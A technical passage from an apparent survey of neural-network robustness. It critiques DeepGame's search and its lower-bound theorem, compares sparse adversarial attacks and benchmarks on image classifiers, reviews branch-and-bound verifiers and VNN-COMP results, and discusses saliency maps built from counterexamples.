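| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

We can learn little about Monte Carlo tree search from DeepGame's lead on MNIST, because DeepGame ran the inflated A* search on sensitivity groups here instead. SafeCV did use tree search, but with SIFT keypoints. The improvement from 27.96 to 6.11 therefore combines the effects of a different search method and much better information about the network, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

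SafeCV's average on MNIST nearly doubled, from 14.1 pixels in the first comparison to 27.96 in the second. The second comparison used a different network and different images, and SafeCV ran for an average of 12 seconds instead of up to a minute. DLV, an earlier verification tool from the same research group, also ran in a two-player mode with SIFT and tree search. It averaged 13.02 pixels but took three minutes per image. The result of such a search evidently depends heavily on its settings and running time.

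There is also reason to be cautious about the margin over Carlini-Wagner. Wu and colleagues limited that attack to 100 iterations, whereas later benchmarks commonly allow 1,000. They also set DeepGame's range to 30 changes, so it could not return a more distant counterexample. They report means and standard deviations without success rates, so readers cannot tell how many difficult images each average excludes.

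L0-TRE, the attack by Ruan and colleagues, doesn't use a game, so it is a useful check on whether DeepGame needed one. It tries several values for each pixel separately and records the largest drop in the network's confidence. It then applies these changes, most damaging first, until the label flips, and removes any that were unnecessary. On CIFAR-10 it found slightly nearer counterexamples than DeepGame in a twentieth of the time, but on MNIST it did clearly worse. Several people worked on both tools, so neither result looks like researchers favouring their own method.

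### The traffic-light network

Wicker and colleagues also attacked the network that won a competition run by Nexar, which had published more than 18,000 dashboard-camera pictures. The network labels each picture as showing a red light, a green light or no light, and is about 90 per cent accurate. Its input is 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 values in total.

On 1,000 pictures, the search took 0.3 seconds per picture and changed the label by altering 4.85 input values on average. If every move changed all three colour values of a pixel, that is between one and two pixels per picture. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90 per cent confidence.

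They then tried to force the label "green" on the 500 pictures that the network had not already labelled green. The search succeeded on all of them, with an average of 3.23 changed values. This average is lower than when any wrong label would do, even though a counterexample labelled green would have counted there too. The most likely explanation is that the first average includes pictures of green lights. If the first search had always found the nearest counterexample, those pictures would have needed about 6.5 changes or more on average. If they needed fewer, the first search missed nearer counterexamples that the second one found.

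The test shows that this network was extremely fragile, because changing one or two pixels was enough to fool it, and a better search could not raise that upper bound. This doesn't mean that a car would have run a red light, since the moves set pixels to extreme values that a camera might never produce. Wicker and colleagues call such cases somewhat artificial because a real controller would also use other sensors.

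### Sparse attacks since then

Attacks that change few input values are called sparse. Because L0 has no slope for a gradient attack to follow, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation, which adds up this quantity over all the input values:

δ² / (δ² + σ)

Here δ is the change to one value and σ is a small constant, set to 0.001 in the experiments. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, almost a full count, and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack follows the gradient of a combined objective that rewards a wrong label and a low count. After each step, it resets every change smaller than a cutoff to zero. It raises the cutoff while the picture is a counterexample, lowers it otherwise, and keeps the sparsest counterexample found.

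On a standard ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of 5 input values and took 1.2 seconds per image. The closest competing method changed 7 and took almost four minutes. The VGG16 examples from 2017 are individual cases from a different network, but they had far more changes, a hundred or more each.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to prevent the kind of uneven comparison described above. It was used to test 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Its software sits between the attack and the network, counts every query, and stops the attack after 2,000 queries. It also saves the best counterexample found during the attack, which many attack programs don't do.

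For each image, the benchmark records the smallest distance that any attack achieved. An attack that matched this distance on every image would score 100 per cent. Among L0 attacks, σ-zero scored 98.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 per cent on ImageNet, and the runner-up on CIFAR-10 scored 85.3 per cent. Some people worked on both σ-zero and the benchmark, but the code is public and the margin is large. The recorded distance is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterexample, so an attack could score 100 per cent even if every attack had missed that counterexample.

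The benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks, and neither study includes the search game. The closest available comparison is with Sparse-RS, a black-box attack that searches at random without a game tree. Cinà and colleagues gave Sparse-RS 2,000 runs of the network per image, and σ-zero 1,000 runs and 1,000 gradient calculations. On one MNIST network, Sparse-RS changed the label of 98.9 per cent of images by altering at most 24 values, slightly more than the 98.1 per cent for σ-zero. Sparse-RS did worse than σ-zero on larger inputs. On one ImageNet network trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 46 per cent of images with up to 100 changes, compared with 79 per cent for σ-zero.

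### When a black-box game still makes sense

Anyone who has the network's weights should start with a gradient attack. This applies even to questions about a single feature, because discarding the gradient everywhere else confines the attack to that feature. Any counterexample the attack finds gives an upper bound on the feature's safe radius, as a committed run of the game does.

The game is a reasonable choice when gradients are unavailable or useless, for example when the network runs on someone else's server or when a processing step before it rounds its inputs. With SIFT features, the game needs only the network's output labels. It also suits inputs that change in fixed steps, and small problems where the program can explore most of the tree. Even then, it is worth running a plain random search such as Sparse-RS with the same number of queries, because the tree adds nothing if random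 search does just as well.

The clearest sign of a weak search is that it fails even when there is no limit on the size of the change. Changing enough pixels can turn almost any picture into a picture of something else, so the success rate should be close to 100 per cent. One older attack in the σ-zero experiments had a success rate of only 15 per cent against a CIFAR-10 network, because it often failed to find a starting point and stopped early. Someone who looked only at these failures would have concluded that the network was very robust.

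A counterexample is not the nearest if restoring some of the changed pixels leaves the wrong label in place, or if a longer run, a different random seed or another attack finds a closer one. The search may also miss the nearest counterexample because of the attack's code. Cinà and colleagues found that one implementation of a strong L1 attack scored 26 per cent on their benchmark, while another scored 91 per cent. The lower-scoring version restarted five times by default and used up its queries before trying smaller changes.

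## Proving that no nearer counterexample exists

A search that finds no counterexample leaves the safe radius unknown, so DeepGame needs another method for its lower bounds. That method has to rule out counterexamples among infinitely many altered pictures after running the network on only some of them. This requires a limit on how much the network's output can change from one picture to the next, and Wu and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant as that limit.

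### How fast a network's output can change

A Lipschitz constant caps how fast a function can change. If a network's confidence in a class has a Lipschitz constant of 10, moving the input by a distance of 0.01 changes that confidence by at most 0.1. The constant depends on the distance metric. For the toy classifier's score, s = 4a + 3b + 2c − 5.5, the constant is 4 in L1, √29 (about 5.39) in L2 and 9 in L∞. The exact formulas for the safe radius divide the score by these same constants.

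Each class has its own constant, which limits how fast its score can change with distance. The margin between the current class and a rival can therefore shrink by at most the sum of their two constants per unit of distance. Suppose a picture has a margin of 0.6 and both constants are 10. The margin cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.6/20 = 0.03, so a single run of the network is enough to prove that every picture nearer than that keeps the label.

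For the toy classifier, this argument gives an L2 radius of 3.5/5.39 = 0.65, which is exactly right because the score is linear and falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Real networks rarely behave like this. Their constant has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, but the confidence usually changes much more slowly around a typical picture, so the radius that one run can certify is far smaller than the true safe radius.

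Each of the usual layers in an image classifier has a Lipschitz constant, the most it can stretch a distance. Finding the smallest valid constant for a whole network is hard, but anyone with the weights can get a loose one by multiplying the layers' constants. The network's constant must be a proven upper limit, because an estimate based on sampled slopes may be too low and make the proof wrong. Wu and colleagues describe their method as mainly black-box because the search itself needs only the constant, but in practice somebody needs the weights to supply it.

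### Letting a grid stand for all inputs

The input furthest from the game's grid of pictures, which has spacing τ, is the one at the centre of a grid cell, half a diagonal away from the corners. With n inputs, the length of the diagonal in the Lk metric is

d(k,τ) = (n τᵏ)^(1/k)

so every input lies within ½d(k,τ) of some grid point. This half-diagonal is the grid error.

| Distance | Grid error | Toy classifier, τ = 0.25 | MNIST digit, τ = 1/255 |
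|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ½nτ | 0.375 | 1.54 |
| L2 | ½√n τ | 0.217 | 0.055 |
| L∞ | ½τ | 0.125 | 0.002 |

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and √784 is 28, so its L2 grid error is 14τ. A step of 1/255 is one grey level in an ordinary image file.

Suppose every grid picture with the original label has a ball of radius ½d(k,τ) around it in which the label never changes. Then any counterexample between the grid points lies within ½d(k,τ) of a grid picture that is also a counterexample. If the nearest counterexample on the grid is at distance D, the true safe radius is between D − ½d(k,τ) and D. Wu and colleagues prove this as their central theorem, along with a matching one for feature robustness.

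The Lipschitz constants provide a way to check the condition. At every grid picture x′ within the range of the search, the following must hold:

d(k,τ) ≤ 2 × margin(x′) / (largest sum of the constants for the picture's class and a rival)

The margin here is calculated for whichever class the network assigns to x′. For an MNIST digit with a margin of 0.6 and constants of 10, 14τ must be at most 0.03 in L2, so τ can be at most 0.0021, or about half a grey level. The smallest margin on the grid determines the step for the whole grid.

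A larger Lipschitz constant thus requires a finer grid. The number of points along each input is roughly proportional to the constant, and the total number of grid points is that number raised to the power n. Wu and colleagues mistakenly describe the total as inversely proportional to the constant. Wu corrects this to "proportional" in her thesis, which still understates the growth.

In the toy classifier with τ = 0.25, the nearest L2 counterexamples on the grid are (0.5, 0.5, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.75, 0.5), with scores of −0.5 and −0.25. Both lie at a distance of 0.75. The true radius is 0.65, so the grid overestimates it by 0.10, which is less than the grid error of 0.217. The theorem's condition doesn't hold here, even though the theorem appears to work well.

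### Why the condition fails once there is a counterexample

The first grid step from the counterexample (0.5, 0.75, 0.5) back towards the original raises c to 0.75. The score becomes 0.25 and the label returns to A, so these two neighbouring grid points have different labels.

Any such walk must include a pair like this, because it starts at a picture with the wrong label and ends at one with the right label. The walk also stays within the range of the search, since every step brings the picture closer to the original. The two neighbours are exactly τ apart in every metric, but the theorem requires the correctly labelled one to have a ball of radius ½d(k,τ) with no counterexamples in it. That radius is ½nτ in L1, which is at least τ with two or more inputs, and ½√n τ in L2, which is at least τ with four or more. In those cases the misclassified neighbour lies inside the ball, so the condition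 fails.

The toy classifier has only three inputs, so in L2 the neighbour is just outside the ball. The condition still fails because the picture (0.5, 0.75, 0.75) has a score of 0.25 and the boundary is only 0.25/5.39 = 0.05 away.

The check based on Lipschitz constants rules out even more cases. Let L be the sum of the two classes' constants. Each neighbour must favour its own class by a margin of at least ½d(k,τ) × L, so the margin between the two classes must change by at least d(k,τ) × L from one neighbour to the other. But a step of length τ can change it by at most τ × L, which is too little whenever d(k,τ) is larger than τ. This is the case in both L1 and L2 for any network with more than one input. In L∞, d(k,τ) equals τ, so the check can succeed only if the margin changes at its maximum possible rate along the entire step.

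So for any realistic image classifier in L1 or L2, the condition can hold only if the grid contains no counterexamples within the range. The theorem can then certify that a region is safe. It cannot bound the error in the distance to a counterexample that the game has found, though Wu and colleagues present this as its main purpose. Their proof is valid, but finding a counterexample contradicts its assumption. The theorem for feature robustness has the same condition and the same problem.

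Without the condition, the grid search can have a large error. For example, a nonlinear network could assign label B to a small region around (0.875, 0.875, 0.875), in the middle of the grid cell next to the original. The true radius would then be less than 0.22, but the grid search would still report 0.75.

### Using a smaller radius

The theorem still gives a lower bound if the range stops short of the nearest grid counterexample. If every grid picture nearer than some radius r passes the margin check, then any input nearer than r − ½d(k,τ) must have the original label, because its closest grid picture is within r.

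The toy classifier with τ = 0.25 needs a score of at least 5.39 × 0.217 = 1.17 at each of these grid points. The nearest ones that fall short, such as (0.5, 0.75, 1) with a score of 0.75, are at distance 0.56. Subtracting the grid error leaves a certified radius of 0.34. A finer grid does better:

- **τ = 0.05.** The grid has 9,261 points and certifies a radius of at least 0.56.
- **τ = 0.01.** The grid has about a million points and certifies at least 0.63.

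All these figures are below 0.65, the figure obtained from the margin at the original image without a grid. A grid can help only when the network's output changes more slowly near that image than its Lipschitz constant allows.

It also has to be small enough to check. To certify any positive L2 radius for an MNIST digit, r must exceed 14τ. Changing 196 of the 784 pixels by one step each moves the image by exactly 14τ, and there are about 10¹⁹⁰ ways to choose those pixels. No search could check them all, and a smaller τ doesn't reduce the number.

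For pictures with 256 grey levels, if τ is 1/255 and the network receives the stored pixel values directly, the grid contains every picture that an image file can hold. No storable counterexample lies between the grid points, so the grid distance is the exact safe radius for these pictures and the grid theorem is unnecessary. The guarantee does not cover values between grey levels, which can arise when software resizes or blurs a picture before classifying it.

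### Lower bounds in the cooperative game

When both players want the nearest counterexample, the game is equivalent to finding the shortest route to one. DeepGame searches for this route with A*, using an "admissible" estimate of the remaining distance, meaning one that is never too high. Wu and colleagues calculate the estimate by dividing the picture's margin by the largest relevant sum of Lipschitz constants, since no counterexample can be nearer than the result.

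In the toy game with τ = 0.5 and L1 distance, the estimate is s/4. The original has a score of 3.5, so its total of distance and estimate is 0.875. Expanding it produces three pictures:

| Picture | Distance | Score | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| (1, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

A* expands the first of these and reaches (0, 1, 1), a counterexample at distance 1. Every other picture on the list has a total of at least 1, so after expanding two pictures the search has proved that no grid counterexample is nearer.

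But the true L1 radius is 0.875, so the proven value of 1 is not a lower bound on it. A* proves lower bounds on the distance to the nearest counterexample on the grid. Converting these into bounds on the true radius requires the grid theorem, which has the difficulties described above.

L2 poses another problem, because the lengths of successive moves do not add up to the distance from the original. With τ = 0.25, the picture (0.5, 1, 1) is at distance 0.5 and has a score of 1.5, so its total is 0.5 + 1.5/5.39 = 0.78. Three more steps lead to the counterexample (0.5, 0.5, 0.75), which is only 0.75 from the original, so the total was too high even though the estimate of the remaining distance was valid. A* still finds the right answer here by approaching from another direction, but with other networks it can return a counterexample that isn't the nearest on the grid. Exploring pictures in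 order of their distance from the original avoids this error but requires expanding more of them.

Wu and colleagues also raise the lower bound each time the search finishes another level of the game tree. They assume that all pictures on a level are equally far from the original. This is true in L1 if no move undoes another, but in L2, t steps on t different pixels move the picture by only √t × τ. Ruling out every picture up to t steps away therefore proves only that the nearest grid counterexample is at least √(t + 1) × τ away in L2, provided the picture has more than t input values. Doubling this bound requires searching about four times as many levels, and each level is much larger than the one before.

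### Lower bounds in the competitive game

A* doesn't suit the competitive game, because the players no longer want the same route. Instead, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, a method from chess programs that skips moves that can't affect the result. "Alpha" is the best distance that Player I can already secure, and "beta" is the smallest distance that Player II has found so far in response to the move being examined.

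In the four-feature picture of a cat, suppose the program has worked out that changing the label takes five changed pixels in the grass, so alpha is 5. If it then finds a counterexample with three changed pixels in the sky, beta for the sky falls to 3. Player I would never choose the sky over the grass, so the program can skip the other ways of changing the sky, even if one of them needs only two pixels.

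Pruning alone would give the exact value of the game on the grid, but only after the program had followed every remaining line of play to its end. To get a lower bound sooner, the program stops at a fixed depth and scores each unfinished play by its distance so far. The final distance can't be smaller than this score as long as the players never undo a step.

If Player I commits to one feature, a lower bound on feature robustness takes much less work than an upper bound, which requires a counterexample in every feature. The lower bound only requires a proof that one feature has no counterexample nearer than some distance, since Player I can always choose that feature. This proof also involves fewer input values. A tenth of a CIFAR-10 image has about 307, which gives an L2 grid error of 8.8τ, compared with 27.7τ for the whole image.

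### How far apart the bounds remained

Wu and colleagues report that their bounds converge. But for one MNIST digit, a 4, the tree search found a counterexample at an L2 distance of 2.84, while A* gave a lower bound of 0.012. The upper bound is more than 200 times the lower one, so together they constrain the radius very little.

The lower figure, 0.012, is about three grey levels on a single pixel. If it is a distance on the grid, subtracting the error of 14τ leaves a positive bound only when τ is below 0.00086. With a step that small, a distance of 0.012 would again require checking at least 10¹⁹⁰ combinations of pixels. The figure could still be a valid bound for all inputs if it came directly from the margin at the original picture.

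The gap was smaller in the competitive game. For the CIFAR-10 ship, the upper bound on feature robustness had fallen to 1.75 and the lower bound ended near 0.5 (one passage gives 0.48, and another describes a rise from 0.42 to 0.56), so the bounds still differed by a factor of three or more. The lower-bound search also showed that each of the three most influential features contained an input value that could change the label on its own. One value can change by at most 1, so the safe radius of the whole image is at most 1.

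For the 70 km/h sign, alpha-beta pruning found single-pixel counterexamples in five of the ten features. The most influential feature became fragile at an L1 distance just above 0.79.

Running times were long for such small images. A* took minutes per round at first and hours once the tree had grown. Alpha-beta pruning took seconds to minutes on small features and up to hours on large ones, though it always finished within minutes when the range d was small enough.

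Wu and colleagues also tested how the bounds depend on the number of inputs. They divided the MNIST digit into ten features and let the search change two of them, then gradually more, up to all ten. Each test had the same budget of 10 rounds of tree search and 1,000 rounds of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as they added features. This is to be expected, because there are more than 300,000 ways to choose two pixels out of 784, and 1,000 rounds of A* can explore only a small fraction of them.

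### How verifiers use the weights

A Lipschitz constant summarizes the network with one number per class. Modern verifiers instead use all the weights to calculate how far each neuron's value can range when the input picture varies within a given region. Most networks in this field use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. These networks are difficult to verify because of "unstable" neurons, whose input may be positive or negative depending on where the picture lies in the region.

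A network with one input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show the method. Suppose its margin is

0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 1)

The simplest approach bounds each part separately. Both ReLU terms range from 0 to 1, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't rule out a counterexample.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the parts depend on the input. Over this region, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(2x − 1) is at least (2x − 1)/4. When the verifier substitutes these lines into the margin, the x terms cancel and leave a lower bound of −0.15. This bound is better because it accounts for the fact that the two terms cannot reach their worst values at the same x, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove that there is no counterexample in the region.

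The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0, where the first ReLU switches on. For negative x, both ReLU terms are 0 and the margin is 0.6. For positive x, the first term is exactly x and the second is at least x − 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the region contains no counterexample. The minimum is exactly 0.1, at x = 0.5.

This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), current verifiers split either the input region or the cases of an unstable neuron, compute new bounds for each part, and continue until they have proved every part safe or found a counterexample. A graphics processor can work on many parts at once. The number of parts may double with each additional neuron they split, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search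 tree that grows exponentially. Verifiers tighten the bounds after every split so that they can close most branches early.

The method has also made one of the original arguments for the game obsolete. In 2018, Wu and colleagues pointed out that CROWN, an early program for linear bound propagation, could compute a bound but not improve it, whereas DeepGame could keep improving both of its bounds. CROWN's successor, α,β-CROWN, can also keep improving its bounds. The α refers to the slopes of the bounding lines, such as the 1/4 in the example, which the program adjusts to get the best bound. The β refers to multipliers that carry the effects of each split into the bounds.

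### What current verifiers can prove

The annual verification competition is the best guide to how large a network these tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition. As in earlier years, the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented cloud machines, using standard formats for the networks and the properties to prove.

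In the 2025 edition, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600. It solved 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and gave no wrong answers. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, running on graphics processors. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2025 problems.

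| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
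| German traffic signs, binary networks | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 43 of 45 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard its problems are to solve. VGG16 is by far the largest network here and the only image classifier with a perfect score, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny and classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but more than a third of their problems remained unsolved after 100 seconds each, with every input value allowed to change by just 1/255. A problem also counts as solved if the tool finds a counterexample, and all 43 solutions for the traffic signs were counterexamples rather than proofs.

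These percentages apply to problems that were harder than average, not to randomly chosen pictures. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets removed problems that a basic version of CROWN could prove, and the transformer set also excludes most pictures for which an attack had found a counterexample.

DeepGame is hard to compare directly because the two use different networks and mostly different metrics. But proving an image safe within some L∞ radius also proves it safe within at least the same L2 radius, since no single value can change by more than the total L2 distance. Proving a change of 0.012 safe in L∞ would therefore match DeepGame's lower bound for the MNIST digit. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues found true L∞ radii that averaged about three times that for their very small network. This suggests, though only roughly, that DeepGame's bound was weak even for its time.

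### How far to trust a proof

A verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs. The 2025 competition tested for bugs with a set of 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported 12 of the problems as safe, and another tool, CORA, wrongly reported 18 as safe. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had supplied the problems.

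Rounding also caused some counterexamples to change the label on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored the competition both with and without a tolerance of one millionth. Without the tolerance, the tool NNV had the top score on the CIFAR-100 set, with 190 proofs out of 200, but when the tolerance was applied, 19 of those answers counted as wrong and its score fell below zero. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

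SobolBox's results are especially relevant to the search game because it was the competition's black-box entrant. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and may report a property as proved if it finds no violation. It finished last, with 55 wrong answers or missing counterexamples under the strict rules and 437 with the tolerance. Its developer describes such "proofs" as unsound. Kaulen and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

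### Applying a verifier to the game's questions

Anyone with the network's weights can now use a verifier for both distances the game was meant to measure. For the maximum safe radius, the verifier can run the kind of binary search that Carlini and colleagues used. For a per-feature safe radius, it fixes every value outside the feature and varies only the values inside it. The VGG16 problems in which only a few pixels change already have this form, and verifiers can use the same restriction to explain a decision. The largest distance proved for any one feature is a lower bound on feature robustness in its simpler sense, with no grid error to subtract.

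## Making a saliency map from counterexamples

An attack or a verifier returns a distance, but a saliency map needs a score for every part of the input. A program can produce these scores in four ways. It can mark the values that changed in the nearest counterexample, measure the distance to the nearest counterexample reachable through each feature, measure how much changing each pixel can lower the network's confidence, or count how often each feature appears across many counterexamples. The maps look alike, but a bright spot means something different in each.

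### Marking the values that changed

To make the simplest map, a program compares the original picture with the nearest counterexample that a search has found and colours every pixel that differs. If the search minimised the L2 distance, each pixel's brightness can also show how much it changed.

Counterexamples often contain unnecessary changes. L0-TRE, the attack by Ruan and colleagues, ranks changes by the damage each does alone, and some may have little effect in combination. According to Wu, the program removes the unnecessary ones by restoring the changed values one at a time and running the network after each. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the restoration. Otherwise it puts the change back.

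With k changed values, one pass takes k runs of the network. One pass may not be enough, because a change that was necessary alongside others can become unnecessary once those others are undone. Repeating the pass until it restores nothing takes at most k(k + 1)/2 runs, or 210 for 20 changed values. Each remaining mark then means that undoing that change, while leaving the others in place, brings back the original label. It doesn't mean that the pixel could change the label alone, or that unmarked pixels are harmless.

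The order in which the program restores values can determine the whole map. The toy classifier, with its score s = 4a + 3b + 2c − 5.5, gives label B to the input (0,0,0), where all three values have fallen from 1 to 0. If the program restores c and then b, the label stays B both times, and only a remains marked. If it restores a first, the score is −1.5 and the label is still B. Restoring either b or c as well would then lose label B, so the map marks both and leaves a unmarked. Neither map can be reduced further, and they have no marked inputs in common. Undoing the least damaging changes first is a sensible default, and here it leads to the nearest L0 counterexample.

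Cleaning up a counterexample can't make up for a poor search. Ruan and colleagues chose a 14-by-14-pixel digit as a difficult case. Their first counterexample changed 27 pixels, but testing pixels in pairs instead of one at a time reduced the number to 3. A map of the first counterexample would have marked at least nine times as many pixels as necessary.

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) compares a map of changed pixels with an ordinary saliency map. The attack starts from a random tenth of the pixels. It changes each one separately to measure the drop in the network's confidence, then alters the pixels that caused the largest drops. Each later round tests only pixels in small squares around those just altered, until the network mislabels the image or the attack reaches its round limit. The attack altered about 200 pixels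 per ImageNet photograph.

This comparison used a gradient saliency map, which scores each pixel by how fast the network's confidence changes when the pixel changes very slightly. The top-scoring tenth of pixels contained over 23 per cent of the pixels the attack altered, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. The attack found some of the same pixels without access to gradients, but about three-quarters of the pixels it altered were outside the top tenth.

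Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan argue that 200 random pixels would almost never overlap this much with the gradient map. The argument is a little too strong, because the attack picks pixels close together, and a cluster can fall entirely inside or outside a bright region. But the attack has no clean-up step, so needless changes may have diluted the overlap.

Wicker and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that random search can sometimes indicate the salient areas of an image. However, the measured overlap comes from that work's guided search, not its purely random attack.

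### Scoring each feature by its safe radius

This map requires a partition of the input into features, a distance metric and a range. For each feature in turn, the program holds all the other values fixed and looks for the nearest counterexample. It then colours the whole feature according to the distance, with the smallest distance brightest. Each feature requires one search or one series of verifier runs. A small change to a bright feature alone is enough to change the label.

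The reliability of the colours depends on how the distances were computed. If they came from an attack, a bright feature is certainly fragile, but a dark one may be robust or may have been searched badly. If they are a verifier's lower bounds, the bright features are the uncertain ones, because they may be robust in ways the verifier could not prove. Dark features are then certainly robust up to the proven distance. If the ranges between the lower and upper bounds for two features overlap, their order is unknown.

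In Wu and colleagues' cat picture, the map would colour the sky as brightly as the cat, because both have a radius of 3 pixels. It would also leave out the nearest counterexample overall, which changes two pixels in different features.

Large features tend to look more sensitive than small ones, because any counterexample that changes only part of a feature also counts for the whole feature. In the toy classifier, neither b nor c can change the label alone, so a map with three single-input features leaves both dark. If b and c form one feature, that feature has an L1 radius of 1.25, because lowering b to 0 takes 3 points off the score and lowering c by 0.25 removes the remaining 0.5. Comparing colours therefore makes most sense when the features are of similar size.

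### Measuring how far each pixel can lower the confidence

Ruan and colleagues score pixels by their subspace sensitivity. A subspace here is the set of all pictures that match the original everywhere except in t chosen input values, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Its sensitivity is

S = c(x₀) − min c(x)

where c is the confidence in the original label, x₀ is the original picture, and the minimum covers every picture x in the subspace. With t = 1, each input value gets its own score. If the network starts with a confidence of 0.97 and the most damaging setting of one pixel reduces it to 0.60, that pixel scores 0.37. A high score means that some setting of the pixel lowers the confidence a lot. The label may well survive, as it must in this example, because no rival class can have a confidence above 0.40.

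The program can't test every setting, so it tries a few evenly spaced ones:

1. It makes an altered copy of the picture for each pixel and each trial value.
2. It stacks the copies from all the pictures in the dataset into one batch and runs the network on them in parallel.
3. For each pixel, it takes the lowest confidence and subtracts it from the original confidence.

For 20 MNIST digits and t = 1, there are 784 × 20 = 15,680 minimisation problems. With four trial values each, they take 62,720 runs of the network. The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. Ruan and colleagues report that this made their attack 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10. On the 14 by 14 digits, the single-pixel analysis took less than 0.1 seconds per image, and they suggest that a program could display the saliency map in real time.

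The number of runs rises quickly with larger pictures and larger groups of pixels. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so three or four trials for each come to roughly half a million runs. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and four trial values per pixel give 16 combinations for each pair, or 4.9 million runs.

We also need to convert scores for pairs into scores for pixels. In the toy classifier, if we measure the drop in s instead of the drop in confidence, changing {a, b} can lower s by 7, {a, c} by 6 and {b, c} by 5. If each input gets the score of its highest-scoring pair, a, b and c get 7, 7 and 6, and the map loses most of its contrast.

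The program tests only a few values, so it can miss the most damaging one. The score it computes may be too low, but never too high. Ruan and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant K to bound the error. If the trial values are ε apart, the error for a single input value is at most Kε/2. In their experiments, ε was between 0.25 and 0.5. For a constant of 10, the bound is 1.25 even at the finer spacing, which guarantees nothing because confidences only range from 0 to 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take 500 trial values per pixel. Ordinary image files can store only 256 levels, so testing all of them would remove the error.

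Sometimes a dimmer pixel in the saliency map can change the label when the brightest one cannot. Ruan and colleagues assume that if changing the most sensitive pixel leaves the label unchanged, changing any other single pixel will too, and their lower bounds rely on this. The assumption is correct for two classes but can fail for three. Suppose the confidences are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Changing the most sensitive pixel makes them 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so confidence in the first class drops by 0.10 but the label stays the same. Changing another pixel makes them 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09, so confidence in the first class drops by only 0.05 but the label changes. Scoring pixels by the original class's margin over its strongest rival, instead of by the confidence in one class, would avoid the problem.

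### Five ImageNet networks and a fox

Ruan and colleagues applied the method to five ImageNet networks on a notebook computer, using 20 randomly chosen photographs. The networks were AlexNet, which has 8 layers, and VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whose names include their number of layers. To make the maps, they scored individual pixels, using trial values 0.3 apart.

Wu discusses the maps for one photograph, of a kit fox. For AlexNet and VGG-19, she found the background more sensitive than the animal. For VGG-16 and the two ResNets, the bright pixels followed the fox's outline more closely, and the counterexamples changed pixels mainly on its face and back. These three networks also had higher estimated safe radii for the photograph than the other two, although each estimate was only the midpoint between an upper and a lower bound.

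The maps cover only one photograph, and Wu judged them by eye, so they don't establish that networks are more robust when they respond to the animal and not to its surroundings. The pattern may be particular to this picture, since VGG-16 and VGG-19 ended up on opposite sides despite their very similar designs. A firmer test would calculate the share of the total score that lies inside the fox's outline, compare it with the outline's share of the area, and repeat this for many photographs.

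Ruan and colleagues describe what appear to be the same maps differently, reporting a large bright area for AlexNet and no vulnerable areas for VGG-16. Both descriptions can be right if the outline in the VGG-16 map is very faint. The colour scale matters here because a program that stretches each map to its own maximum makes a faint outline look as bright as a strong one. Readers can then compare where the networks are sensitive, but not how sensitive they are.

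Ruan and colleagues suggest adapting the same calculation to produce maps for hidden neurons instead of the network's output, presumably by measuring how far each pixel can change a neuron's activation.

### The ship and the speed-limit sign

DeepGame's sensitivity groups form a coarse map of the same kind. Wu and colleagues colour each pixel in the CIFAR-10 ship image by the feature it belongs to, numbered from 1 (most influential) to 10 (least), and the colours roughly show the ship's silhouette.

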